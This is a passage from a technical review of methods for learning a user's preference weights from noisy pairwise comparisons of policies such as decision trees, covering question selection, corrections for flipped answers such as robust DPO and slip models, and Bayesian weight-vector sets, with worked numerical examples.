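3. Weaken the benchmark, by running it only some of the time and otherwise doing nothing, until the user can't distinguish it from the next policy. (If the next policy is the better one, weaken that instead.)
4. Solve the resulting equations for the weights.

For example, suppose the benchmark scores (1, 0) on two objectives, the other policy scores (0, 1), and the user's true weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The program halves the search range with each question, asking the user to compare the second policy with the benchmark run 50% of the time, then 75%, 62.5% and 68.75%. At 68.75%, the diluted benchmark is worth 0.4125 to the user and the second policy 0.4. If the user can't see differences below 0.02, they call this a tie. The program then solves 0.6875 θ₁ = θ₂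 with θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and estimates the weights as 0.593 and 0.407.

Shao and colleagues prove that the user's loss of utility is at most proportional to the cube root of the threshold. Halving this bound therefore requires a user who can see differences one eighth as large. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of independent objectives and is already about 14,000 with four. A variant reduces this factor to about 20 by ignoring directions in which no policy scores much, but the designer must then know the threshold approximately. The program can estimate the threshold by asking the user to compare a policy with slightly weakened versions of itself.

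The estimate of the weights is also unreliable when the benchmark is worth little to the user, because the same threshold is then a large fraction of its value and the exchange rates become imprecise. The same is true when a policy's scores are nearly a multiple of the benchmark's, because, as with the near-ties described earlier, the policy gives almost no information about the remaining direction. The program therefore chooses a benchmark the user likes and policies that differ as much as possible.

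The dilution step doesn't carry over directly to the size of a decision tree, because running a twelve-leaf tree half the time doesn't turn it into a six-leaf tree. But the program could vary the number of leaves instead. To learn how many extra leaves the auditor would accept in exchange for a position test, it might ask about ten, then five, seven and six. The true rate is 6.7, so the questions get harder as the search approaches it. A search that halves the range can't recover from a wrong answer. With β = 10 and no way to declare a tie, the auditor answers the four questions correctly 62%, 56%, 51% and 52% of the time, and gets all four right in only 9% of sessions.

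If the auditor could say "can't tell" whenever the gap was below 0.03, the search would stop at the second question with an answer of five leaves, which is imprecise but not badly wrong. An exchange-rate search therefore works much better for users who report ties than for users who guess.

### Asking the same question again

The obvious remedy for an unreliable answer is to repeat the question. At a flip rate of 20%, the majority of three independent answers is wrong 10.4% of the time. In a search with four steps, this lowers the chance of at least one wrong turn from 59% to 36%, but it takes up to twelve questions instead of four. Asking a third time only when the first two answers disagree reduces the average to 2.3 questions per step.

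For learning weights, asking three different questions is usually better than asking one question three times. Three different questions yield up to 0.83 bits of information if each splits the plausible weights evenly, while three answers to one question yield 0.59. A program that records only the majority answer gets 0.52, because it doesn't record whether the vote was unanimous. A unanimous result is wrong 1.5% of the time, while a two-to-one result is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single answer.

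Asking about trees that differ more can also improve accuracy more than repeating a question. The auditor correctly picks the three-leaf tree over the twelve-leaf tree 72% of the time, and the majority of three such answers is right 81% of the time. If the program could find two trees with every difference doubled, a single question about them would get the right answer 87% of the time.

All these figures assume that each answer is wrong independently of the others. If half of all users instead remember their first answer and repeat it, the majority answer is wrong 15% of the time. When three answers match, they are wrong 14% of the time, while assuming independence would give a risk of only 1.5%. A user who misunderstands what a leaf is will also repeat the mistake, even on different questions and without remembering earlier answers.

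Repeating questions is still useful for measuring how noisy the user's answers are, as in the kidney studies, and a few repeated pairs are enough for a rough estimate.

### Letting the user say more

A user who can answer "about equal" doesn't have to guess. Bıyık and colleagues add this option by giving each tree a handicap δ, so that the user picks the first tree with probability

1 / (1 + exp(δ − β θ·Δ)),

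picks the second with the same formula and the sign of the gap reversed, and otherwise says that they are about equal. With δ = 1, the auditor picks the three-leaf tree 49% of the time, the twelve-leaf tree 12% of the time and neither 39% of the time. Wrong choices drop from 28% to 12%, and "about equal" is itself informative because it says that the gap is small. In the simulations, the option reduced the number of wrong answers on every task.

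A ranking produces several comparisons at once. Zintgraf and colleagues had people rank policies or sort them into groups, and found that both methods outperformed pairwise comparisons. Their participants liked ranking best. A ranking of five trees implies ten comparisons, but these are not independent. Five trees have 120 possible orders, so the ranking contains at most 6.9 bits of information, and a user who mistakenly puts the best tree last reverses four comparisons. A program that treats all ten as independent will overestimate the certainty of its results.

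Asking the user to pick the best of three options can in theory yield more information than asking them to pick between two, but it does not always work better. Suppose the user answers truthfully 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random. A choice between two options then has a 20% flip rate and yields up to 0.28 bits, while a choice among three yields up to 0.48. Pallone and colleagues warn against using entropy to set the number of options, because by that measure more options are always better, and real users probably become less reliable as the list grows. In their simulations, three-way choices predicted the user's later choices better only when noise was low and the program started with little information about the user. With high noise, the program learned nothing about the user from three-way choices, and two-way choices did better.

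*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* uses a slider to let the user show how much better one option is. The slider improved learning in simulations and in two small user studies. But the user has to give a number again, which brings back some of the difficulty that comparisons were meant to avoid.

### Does careful selection beat random questions?

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They simulated users with linear preferences over 3 to 15 features, asked each one 5 to 50 questions, and measured how well the learned weights predicted the answers to 1,000 new comparisons. They compared two selection rules with random questions. One rule picked the pair closest to a predicted tie, and the other, a Bayesian rule, picked the pair with the highest information gain.

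The results depended on the kind of noise. When the researchers added a random error to the utility gap, the Bayesian rule beat random questions even at high noise levels. With a standard deviation of 2, it was ahead after as few as 20 questions. That much noise reverses roughly one answer in ten on random pairs with five to ten features. The rule that looks for ties beat random questions when there was little noise, but lost its advantage as the noise grew. This is to be expected if users answer near-ties almost at random.

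When the weights varied from question to question, at almost every noise level neither rule did better than random questions. One likely reason is that a wider difference between the options no longer makes answers more reliable. If the user's weight on leaves fluctuates, doubling the difference in leaves doubles both the gap in utility and its fluctuation.

Selecting questions sometimes worked worse than asking random ones when the user's preferences changed partway through. With five features, the Bayesian rule generally recovered and overtook random questions within 10 to 20 more answers. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both selection rules did no better than random questions and sometimes worse. Unlike random questioning, both rules base each new question on earlier answers, so they kept refining an outdated estimate of the user's preferences.

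Choosing questions by rule also lost most of its benefit when the model didn't match the user. Keswani and colleagues simulated users whose preferences followed a small decision tree, while the learner fitted linear weights. With few features, both rules did about as well as random questions or worse, and with many features the Bayesian rule was only marginally better. The advantage over random questions also shrank as the learner's list omitted more of the features users cared about.

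These experiments used simulated answers, but the results are consistent with PASTEL's ablation, in which random questions did about as well as those chosen by PASTEL's own rule.

A newer test suggests that prior data about users can matter more than how a program picks its questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from earlier users which preferences tend to occur together, then asks each new user up to five questions about how a chatbot should respond. A simple linear model of these correlations matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a neural network trained to ask questions by trial and error. Most of the gain came from the learned correlations, and choosing questions adaptively saved one more question per conversation. The users stated their preferences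 directly instead of comparing options, so the saving could be different for trees. Still, if most people who dislike deep trees also dislike trees with many leaves, a program that starts with this information needs fewer answers and is less affected by each wrong one.

### Planning several questions ahead

Most rules choose the question that looks best now. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, plan a whole sequence of questions with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to choose moves in Go. The search tree maps possible questions and answers and is unrelated to the decision tree that the user will receive. Before each question, the program simulates 300 possible continuations, running more of them from the opening sequences that have done well so far, and then asks the first question of the most promising branch. It values a question by how much the answer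 should reduce the variance of its estimate.

The researchers compared this planner with random questions and five other rules, two of which looked two questions ahead. The simulated users had 6 to 10 options and answered two, four, six or eight questions. The planner left the least uncertainty on average by all three of the paper's measures. It ended with a lower variance than random questions in 588 of 640 runs, and a lower variance than the best one-step rule in 466. Its advantage tended to grow with the number of questions.

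This test scored the planner on the kind of uncertainty it was built to reduce. It didn't check the estimates against the users' true preferences, and less uncertainty doesn't guarantee a better estimate. The description of the test also doesn't mention reversed answers. With noisy users, a long plan has more chances to depend on a wrong answer, although the planner recalculates after every reply.

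The proof that choosing one question at a time is optimal assumes that an even split is available at every step. Eight options make only 28 pairs, so a question asked now can use up a split that would be useful later. Planning ahead can therefore beat one-step rules, as it did here. A program that evolves hundreds of trees has tens of thousands of pairs to choose from and can nearly always find one close to an even split, so planning ahead should help less with decision trees than it did with eight options.

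## How can a learner allow for wrong answers it has already received?

If a user has answered 40 comparisons and accidentally chose the wrong option in about four, the program can't identify which four. It can correct its fit for the expected share of errors, or give less weight to answers that look wrong. It can also keep many candidate weight vectors, so that one wrong answer doesn't rule out the right vector. Keeping many vectors looks the most promising for sessions this short, but the published tests of this method didn't use decision-tree policies.

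### Correcting for a known flip rate

Let p be the predicted probability that the user picks the first tree. An ordinary fit minimises the total loss over the answers, where ℓ(1) = −ln p if the user picks the first tree and ℓ(0) = −ln(1 − p) if the user picks the second. Now suppose that slips reverse a known share ε of the answers. We want a corrected loss ℓ* whose average over the slips equals the loss on the answer the user meant to give:

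(1 − ε) ℓ*(1) + ε ℓ*(0) = ℓ(1)
(1 − ε) ℓ*(0) + ε ℓ*(1) = ℓ(0).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates ℓ*(0). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

ℓ*(y) = ((1 − ε) ℓ(y) − ε ℓ(1 − y)) / (1 − 2ε).

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use this loss in robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model.

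Take the earlier user with βθ = (1, 3), who answers 73.1% of questions about the first feature correctly, or 68.5% after 10% flips. Minimising the corrected loss sets the predicted probability to

(0.685 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.731,

which is the rate without flips. The same step turns 86.2% back into 95.3% for the second feature, and the ratio between the weights returns to 3.

Label smoothing uses a similar formula, but with a plus sign where the correction has a minus: (1 − ε) ℓ(y) + ε ℓ(1 − y). On average, it has the same effect as flipping another 10% of the answers. It moves the prediction for the first feature from 68.5% to 64.8%, further from the truth, and lowers the ratio between the weights from 2.4 to 2.2. Smoothing is useful when a handful of answers all agree, because an ordinary fit would increase the weights without limit, while smoothing stops the increase once the prediction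 reaches 90%. It limits the program's confidence but doesn't undo the flips, which may be why it helped so little in B-Pref.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO tolerated flipped labels better than plain or smoothed DPO in two language tasks. They also cite another team's finding that smoothing improved reward models trained on noisy preferences, so smoothing may be better than no adjustment.

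The corrected loss has the opposite weakness, because it can make a weight grow without limit. At ε = 0.1, it treats each answer as 1.125 or −0.125 instead of 1 or 0. The weight grows this way if the user gets at least 18 of 20 questions about a feature right, which makes the corrected rate 100% or more. For the example user, this would happen in about 47% of sessions with 20 questions on the second feature. The program therefore has to cap the weights or use a prior on their size.

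With 40 answers and a 10% flip rate, the correction removes a bias only about a third as large as the random error that remains, so it is more useful for large datasets than for a single session.

### When the program doesn't know the flip rate

The next table shows what a program using the corrected loss would learn from unlimited answers if the true flip rate were 10% but the correction used a different rate.

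| Assumed flip rate | First weight | Second weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 1.83 | 2.4 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 2.22 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 12% | 1.06 | 3.72 | 3.5 |
| 15% | 1.17 | no limit | – |

Overestimating the flip rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. The user gets 13.8% of the questions about the second feature wrong, so assuming a flip rate above that gives a corrected success rate of more than 100%. An estimate that is too low leaves some of the bias in place but adds no new error.

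*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that most real annotation has a flip rate between 5% and 20%, which is too wide a range to determine what rate to use here. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known rate ε in their proofs and tune it in practice by cross-validation, fitting on some answers and checking the predictions on others. Because those other answers also contain flips, the program should compare them with ε + (1 − 2ε)p rather than with the predicted probability p, or it will favour a fit that ignores the flips.

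Forty answers are too few to estimate a single user's flip rate accurately. A more direct method is to include questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a tree and one that is worse in every way, but this would take too many questions. If the user got five out of five right, the flip rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Even 20 correct answers, half the session, would rule out only rates above 14%. Repeated questions have the same problem. A designer would do better to estimate a typical rate from many earlier users.

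The rationality coefficient β is easier to estimate. If the absolute values of the weights in θ sum to 1 by convention, β is the sum of the absolute values in the fitted βθ. For the auditor, with βθ = (4, −2, −3, 1), β is 10. A fit that ignores slips underestimates β. For the user with βθ = (1, 3), β is 4, but flipping 10% of the answers reduces the estimate to 2.6.

Estimating β and ε separately requires some easy questions, because near a tie the answers depend only on the product (1 − 2ε)β.

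### Is a surprising answer a mistake?

Suppose a program's current estimate gives the user a 95% chance of picking the smaller of two trees, while a rival estimate gives only a 5% chance. The program is 90% sure of the current estimate, but the user picks the larger tree. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

The answer was probably right, and it gave the program far more information than the expected answer would have. The expected answer would only have raised the program's confidence from 90% to 99.4%. If the program had started at 99% confidence, the same unexpected answer would have lowered that only to 84%, and the answer would probably be a mistake. The same answer can therefore be the most informative of the session or a mistake, depending on how confident the program was beforehand.

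The program can build this into the fit by using the slip model, the earlier formula that adds slips to Bradley–Terry noise. It is equivalent to a user who answers at random with probability 2ε and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the chance that the Bradley–Terry part of the model gives to the answer the user chose, the probability that the answer was not random is

(1 − 2ε)p / (ε + (1 − 2ε)p).

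The fit multiplies the usual push on the weights by this probability. The table compares the strength of the push under four losses, with ε = 0.1. A negative number means the answer pushes the weights away from the option the user picked.

| Chance the model gave the answer | Ordinary fit | Label smoothing | Corrected loss | Slip model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
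| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |

Only the slip model largely ignores an answer to which it assigns almost no probability. The corrected loss instead makes a larger update after every answer, and the errors cancel out over a large sample.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) turns this difference into a formal test. A flipped answer should lose its influence on the fit as the model becomes more certain that it is wrong. The paper proves that Dr. DPO, another DPO variant meant to be robust, fails this test.

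Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject the slip model's loss because its average over the flips differs from the loss on clean answers. But if ε is right and the rest of the model holds, the loss is the true likelihood of the answers, so the estimate still approaches the right weights as the sample grows. A more serious drawback is that the loss can have several minima. If the early estimate of the weights is large in magnitude and points in the wrong direction, the fit will treat the correct answers as slips.

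### Filtering out suspect answers

Some methods discard suspicious answers. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes one such filter, RIME, from 2024, which drops an answer when it differs too much from the model's prediction. For a yes-or-no answer, the difference is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer, so a threshold of 2.3 would drop every answer that the model gave less than a 10% chance. The threshold changes during training. RIME also keeps asking people new questions, so it can replace the answers it drops.

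Reducing the influence of an answer is safer than deleting it, because a program with 40 fixed answers can't replace the ones it deletes, and some surprising answers are genuine. When 10% of answers are flipped, about 31% of the example user's wrong answers on the second feature are ordinary Bradley–Terry errors, whose frequency indicates how strongly the user feels. If a filter removed all the wrong answers, the estimated weight on that feature would grow without limit.

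In *PEARL*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) use preference labels borrowed from a related robot task, which introduces errors. They point out that reversing one label reverses the direction in which that pair of recordings pushes the reward. Their model therefore gives every reward a mean and a variance, so it can represent uncertainty about a recording instead of settling on a single value. The errors they studied came from the transfer between tasks, so the results may not apply to people's mistakes.

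### Learning from groups of winners and losers

Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, avoids relying on individual comparisons by putting all the preferred recordings in one set and all the rejected ones in another, discarding which recording beat which. A neural network learns a representation that separates preferred behaviour from rejected behaviour. The reward for new behaviour is its cosine similarity to the representation of the preferred set. SARA doesn't need to know the flip rate.

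They tested SARA on preferences collected from people, after reversing 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels. Its performance stayed stable up to 20%, while individual rival methods lost up to 73% on some datasets. At 40%, every method got worse. Across 24 combinations of task and noise level, SARA's advantage over each rival was statistically significant. (The 0% condition already contained whatever mistakes the original labellers had made.)

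Stable performance on tasks like these can be misleading. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that on D4RL, a common collection of recorded behaviour, an agent can learn to do well even from random or negative rewards, because the training algorithm keeps it close to the recorded behaviour, which may already be good. Rajaram and colleagues partly answer this objection, since SARA's rewards also correlated better with the true rewards than those of competing methods did at every noise level.

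SARA's neural networks would be hard to train on 40 answers, but its central idea has a simple counterpart for decision trees. The learner subtracts the average feature vector of the losing trees from that of the winning trees. Because each comparison contributes one winner and one loser, the result equals the average signed feature difference described earlier. This method works with any number of answers and resists random flips, but as before, the result can point the wrong way even when no answers are flipped.

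### Losses that work at any flip rate

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds on another way to avoid estimating ε. The paper uses symmetric losses, for which the loss on an answer and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant, C. If slips reverse a share ε of the answers, the average loss is

(1 − ε) ℓ(y) + ε (C − ℓ(y)) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(y) + εC.

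The weights that minimise this are the same for any ε below one half. The simplest symmetric loss counts 1 for each answer the weights contradict and 0 for each answer they agree with.

Counting mistakes discards the information about strength that the error rates contain, so this approach depends on questions that trade one feature against another.

### When errors don't occur at random

Many of these methods assume that every answer is equally likely to be wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested errors that depend on the behaviour being compared, for example on the margin between the two options. The leading noise-robust method got significantly worse in some settings, and a method with no protection against noise beat it in most of them. This matters for decision trees because the kidney studies suggest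 that people's errors are concentrated on close pairs, so a filter designed for uniform errors may do more harm than the errors themselves.

Some datasets seem to contain more wrong answers than right ones. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that people's labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of comparisons for one version of a pen-handling task and 55% for another. No correction based on flips can fix this without outside information, because weights θ with a flip rate of 60% predict exactly the same answers as weights −θ with a flip rate of 40%. However, the labellers may have been judging the recordings by something other than the task's official reward, rather than making errors. In that case, a program that matched their labels would serve them well.

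### Keeping many weight vectors

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible weight vector. After each answer, it multiplies each vector's probability by the probability that a user with those weights would give that answer. For example, the only candidates might be the auditor and the operator from the first example. If the user picks the twelve-leaf tree, the odds shift towards the operator by a factor of 3.4, and if the user picks the three-leaf tree, the odds shift towards the auditor by a factor of 19. The second shift is larger because the auditor might easily pick the larger tree by mistake, while the operator would rarely pick the smaller one.

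No answer reduces a weight vector's probability to zero, so later answers can correct an early mistake. At the end, the program recommends the tree with the highest average utility. For linear preferences, this is the best tree under the average of the weight vectors. The program needs a prior and a model of the noise, but it can treat β and ε as unknowns with their own priors. This approach suits a session of 20 to 40 answers because the average reflects the remaining uncertainty.

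Its main cost is computing time. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, propose a faster method that needs neither a prior nor a flip rate:

1. Draw several thousand weight vectors at random.
2. For each vector, count how many of the user's answers it contradicts.
3. Keep the vectors whose count is within two of the lowest.
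4. Ask the user to compare two options that different surviving vectors rate best. If they all agree on the best option, stop and recommend it.

If the user reverses answers at a rate ε, a vector that disagrees with the true one on K questions will conflict with K(1 − 2ε) more of the user's answers, on average, than the true vector does. With K = 10 and ε = 10%, the average difference is eight, and the chance that the difference is two or less is about 1%. With ε = 20%, that chance is 12%.

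If the flip rate ε is fixed and all vectors start out equally likely, each additional answer a vector contradicts makes it less probable by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 at a flip rate of 10%. Ranking vectors by how many answers they contradict therefore gives the same order as ranking them by Bayesian probability.

Escamocher and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the next question. One compares the two options that score highest under the most surviving vectors, and the other compares the pair that divides the vectors most evenly. The table shows their results for 100 simulated users with a 10% flip rate, each choosing among 1,000 options with four features.

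| Method | Questions | Computing time per question | Found the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible vectors, most-favoured pair | 22.2 | 0.04 s | 100% |
| Plausible vectors, most even split | 17.6 | 0.5 s | 99% |
| Bayesian | 17.9 | 3.7 s | 99% |
| Minimax regret, trusting every answer | 7.8 | 3.4 s | 34% |

The last method in the table discards every vector that contradicts an answer. It stops early, but a single wrong answer can rule out the true weights, and the chance that eight answers in a row are all right is only 43%. With three to six features, both versions of the plausible-vector method needed 11 to 36 questions and found the best option at least 97% of the time.

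In another test with four features and 10,000 vectors, the faster version found the best option every time at flip rates up to 15%, 94% of the time at 20%, and 88% of the time at 25%. The allowance of two mistakes explains the decline. A vector with two more contradictions than another is 81 times less probable at a 10% flip rate, so discarding it is fairly safe, but it is only nine times less probable at 25%. A larger allowance would help but require more questions.

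These are the most encouraging results for a short session, but the simulated users make the task easier than real people would, because they answer 90% of questions correctly even when two options are almost tied. The best of 1,000 options are likely to be very close, and a real user might be close to guessing between them. The program would then find the best option less often, though the user would lose little by getting one that is almost as good.

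### A budget for inconsistency

Vayanos and colleagues also keep a set of possible weights but give the user's errors a limited total size. If the user picks the first option in question k, the program normally requires θ·Δₖ to be at least zero. They relax this to

θ·Δₖ ≥ −eₖ, with each eₖ ≥ 0 and e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K ≤ Γ.

In the program, the budget Γ limits the total utility that the user can have given up by answering wrongly. The program then minimises the largest regret across the remaining weight vectors.

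In the earlier example with trees A, B and C, suppose the user gives reward a weight of 0.6 and truly prefers B to A by 0.08, but picks A by mistake. A program that treats this answer as correct infers that the reward weight is at least 0.71, so it recommends A and wrongly guarantees zero regret. With a budget of 0.1, the program infers only that the weight is at least 0.57. It still recommends A after this one answer, but it correctly guarantees a regret of at most 0.1. The true weight also remains possible, so further answers can lead the program back to B.

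The designer has to choose the error budget Γ, and Vayanos and colleagues suggest deriving it from the size of the random errors in utility. With σ = 0.12 (roughly equivalent to β = 10), their formula gives a budget of about 0.97 for 20 questions at 90% confidence. An auditor who answers 20 questions, each with a utility gap of 0.1, would get about 5.4 wrong on average and use up about 0.54 of the budget. The budget suits errors on close pairs, but one slip on a very easy question can use up most of it. A method that counts mistakes treats that slip like any other.

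In the simulations, the program chose each new question in under a second. The guaranteed score for the worst-off user rose from 0.62 after one question to 0.87 after five, but only to 0.91 after ten. Choosing all the questions in advance took 35 seconds for one question and more than two hours for ten. The tests stopped at ten questions, so they don't show how the method would perform with 40.

Vayanos and colleagues also applied the method to choosing among policies for allocating housing to homeless people. The policies differed in fairness, efficiency and interpretability, so choosing among them is similar to choosing among decision trees.

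### Deliberate or arbitrary corruption

In the worst case, an opponent chooses how to corrupt the answers. Cao and colleagues include such an opponent in their study of users who state their priorities. With probability ε, the opponent shuffles the user's weights among the objectives before the user ranks them, and may take earlier answers into account.

They prove that with L complete rankings of D objectives, no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times

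1 / ((1 − 2ε) √(DL)).

Once the corruption rate ε reaches ½ − 2/(D√L), which is 39% for 20 rankings of four objectives, the guaranteed error stops shrinking. At 50%, the problem is impossible with any amount of data, because if half of a user's answers reflect one set of weights and half reflect another, the learner cannot tell which set is the user's own.

The estimator gives every ranking its own correction, δ, and applies a penalty η to the size of each correction. Because of this penalty, the best correction is zero for most rankings, and only a ranking that strongly contradicts the others gets a nonzero one.

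A simpler version of the idea, from 2024, applies to pairwise comparisons and uses a single number to correct each one. The penalty caps each answer's influence on the fit at η. With η = 0.5, an answer to which the model gave almost no probability has no more influence than one to which it gave a probability of 0.5. This limits the damage from a few extreme answers, but it doesn't undo random flips. For the user with βθ = (1, 3) and 10% flips, the capped fit gives a ratio of 2.0, which is further from the true ratio of 3 than the ordinary fit's 2.4.

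The proven error bound for Cao and colleagues' estimator has a similar limitation. Part of the bound is proportional to ε and doesn't shrink as more answers arrive, so the bound approaches zero only if corruption becomes rarer over time. The proof also requires a penalty of at least D³/3, or about 21 for four objectives. One ranking of four objectives can push the weights with a force of at most about 4.2, so a penalty that large would make every correction zero and the estimator would match an ordinary fit. In their experiments, the researchers tune η.

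With 20% of the rankings corrupted, their program had lower regret over thousands of rounds than all the programs it was compared with. It also observed the user's utility for every option it chose, which a program that only asks for comparisons never does. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well the program would work in a session of 40 comparisons.

### What would change in PASTEL

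None of these corrections comes with a test on decision-tree policies. Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL only with its ordinary update.

The corrected loss would be the easiest to add. PASTEL would count the user's answer as (o − ε)/(1 − 2ε) instead of o, where o is 1 if the user chose the first tree and 0 if they chose the second. In the earlier example, one reversed answer would then lower the 88% prediction to 73% instead of 75%, but about three expected answers, instead of five, would restore it. But the estimate would keep growing even when every answer agrees with it, so PASTEL would also have to limit the estimate's length.

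The slip model would multiply each update by the probability that the answer was not random. The reversed answer would then lower the prediction only from 88% to 83%. At the start of a session, when predictions are near 50%, the multiplier is about 0.8 for every answer, so PASTEL would still learn from surprising answers. This requires short starting vectors. If PASTEL starts with a long vector that points the wrong way, it will treat the user's correct answers as slips.

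Neither change would let PASTEL re-evaluate an answer, because it uses each one only once. The third answer may look reasonable when the user gives it but turn out to be an obvious slip after 20 more. To catch such slips, PASTEL could store every answer and replace its three estimates with several thousand weight vectors, each with a probability that it recalculates from all the answers under the slip model. This calculation is small for 40 answers about four features. Escamocher and colleagues took about 0.04 seconds to update the counts for 4,000 vectors.

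The evolutionary search would need adapting, since PASTEL can't breed trees for thousands of vectors. It could breed them for the average vector and for two or three probable vectors whose highest-ranked trees are very different. PASTEL would also have to work out which tree ranks highest under each vector whenever the set of trees changes. This took Escamocher and colleagues about 16 seconds for 1,000 options and 4,000 vectors. Repeating it after each of 20 questions would add about five minutes, roughly doubling a session's computing time, unless the implementation were faster.

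At the end, PASTEL could recommend the tree with the highest average utility instead of taking a vote among three estimates. It could also report how much the user might lose under the other probable vectors. If that loss were large, the user could answer a few more questions before accepting the tree.
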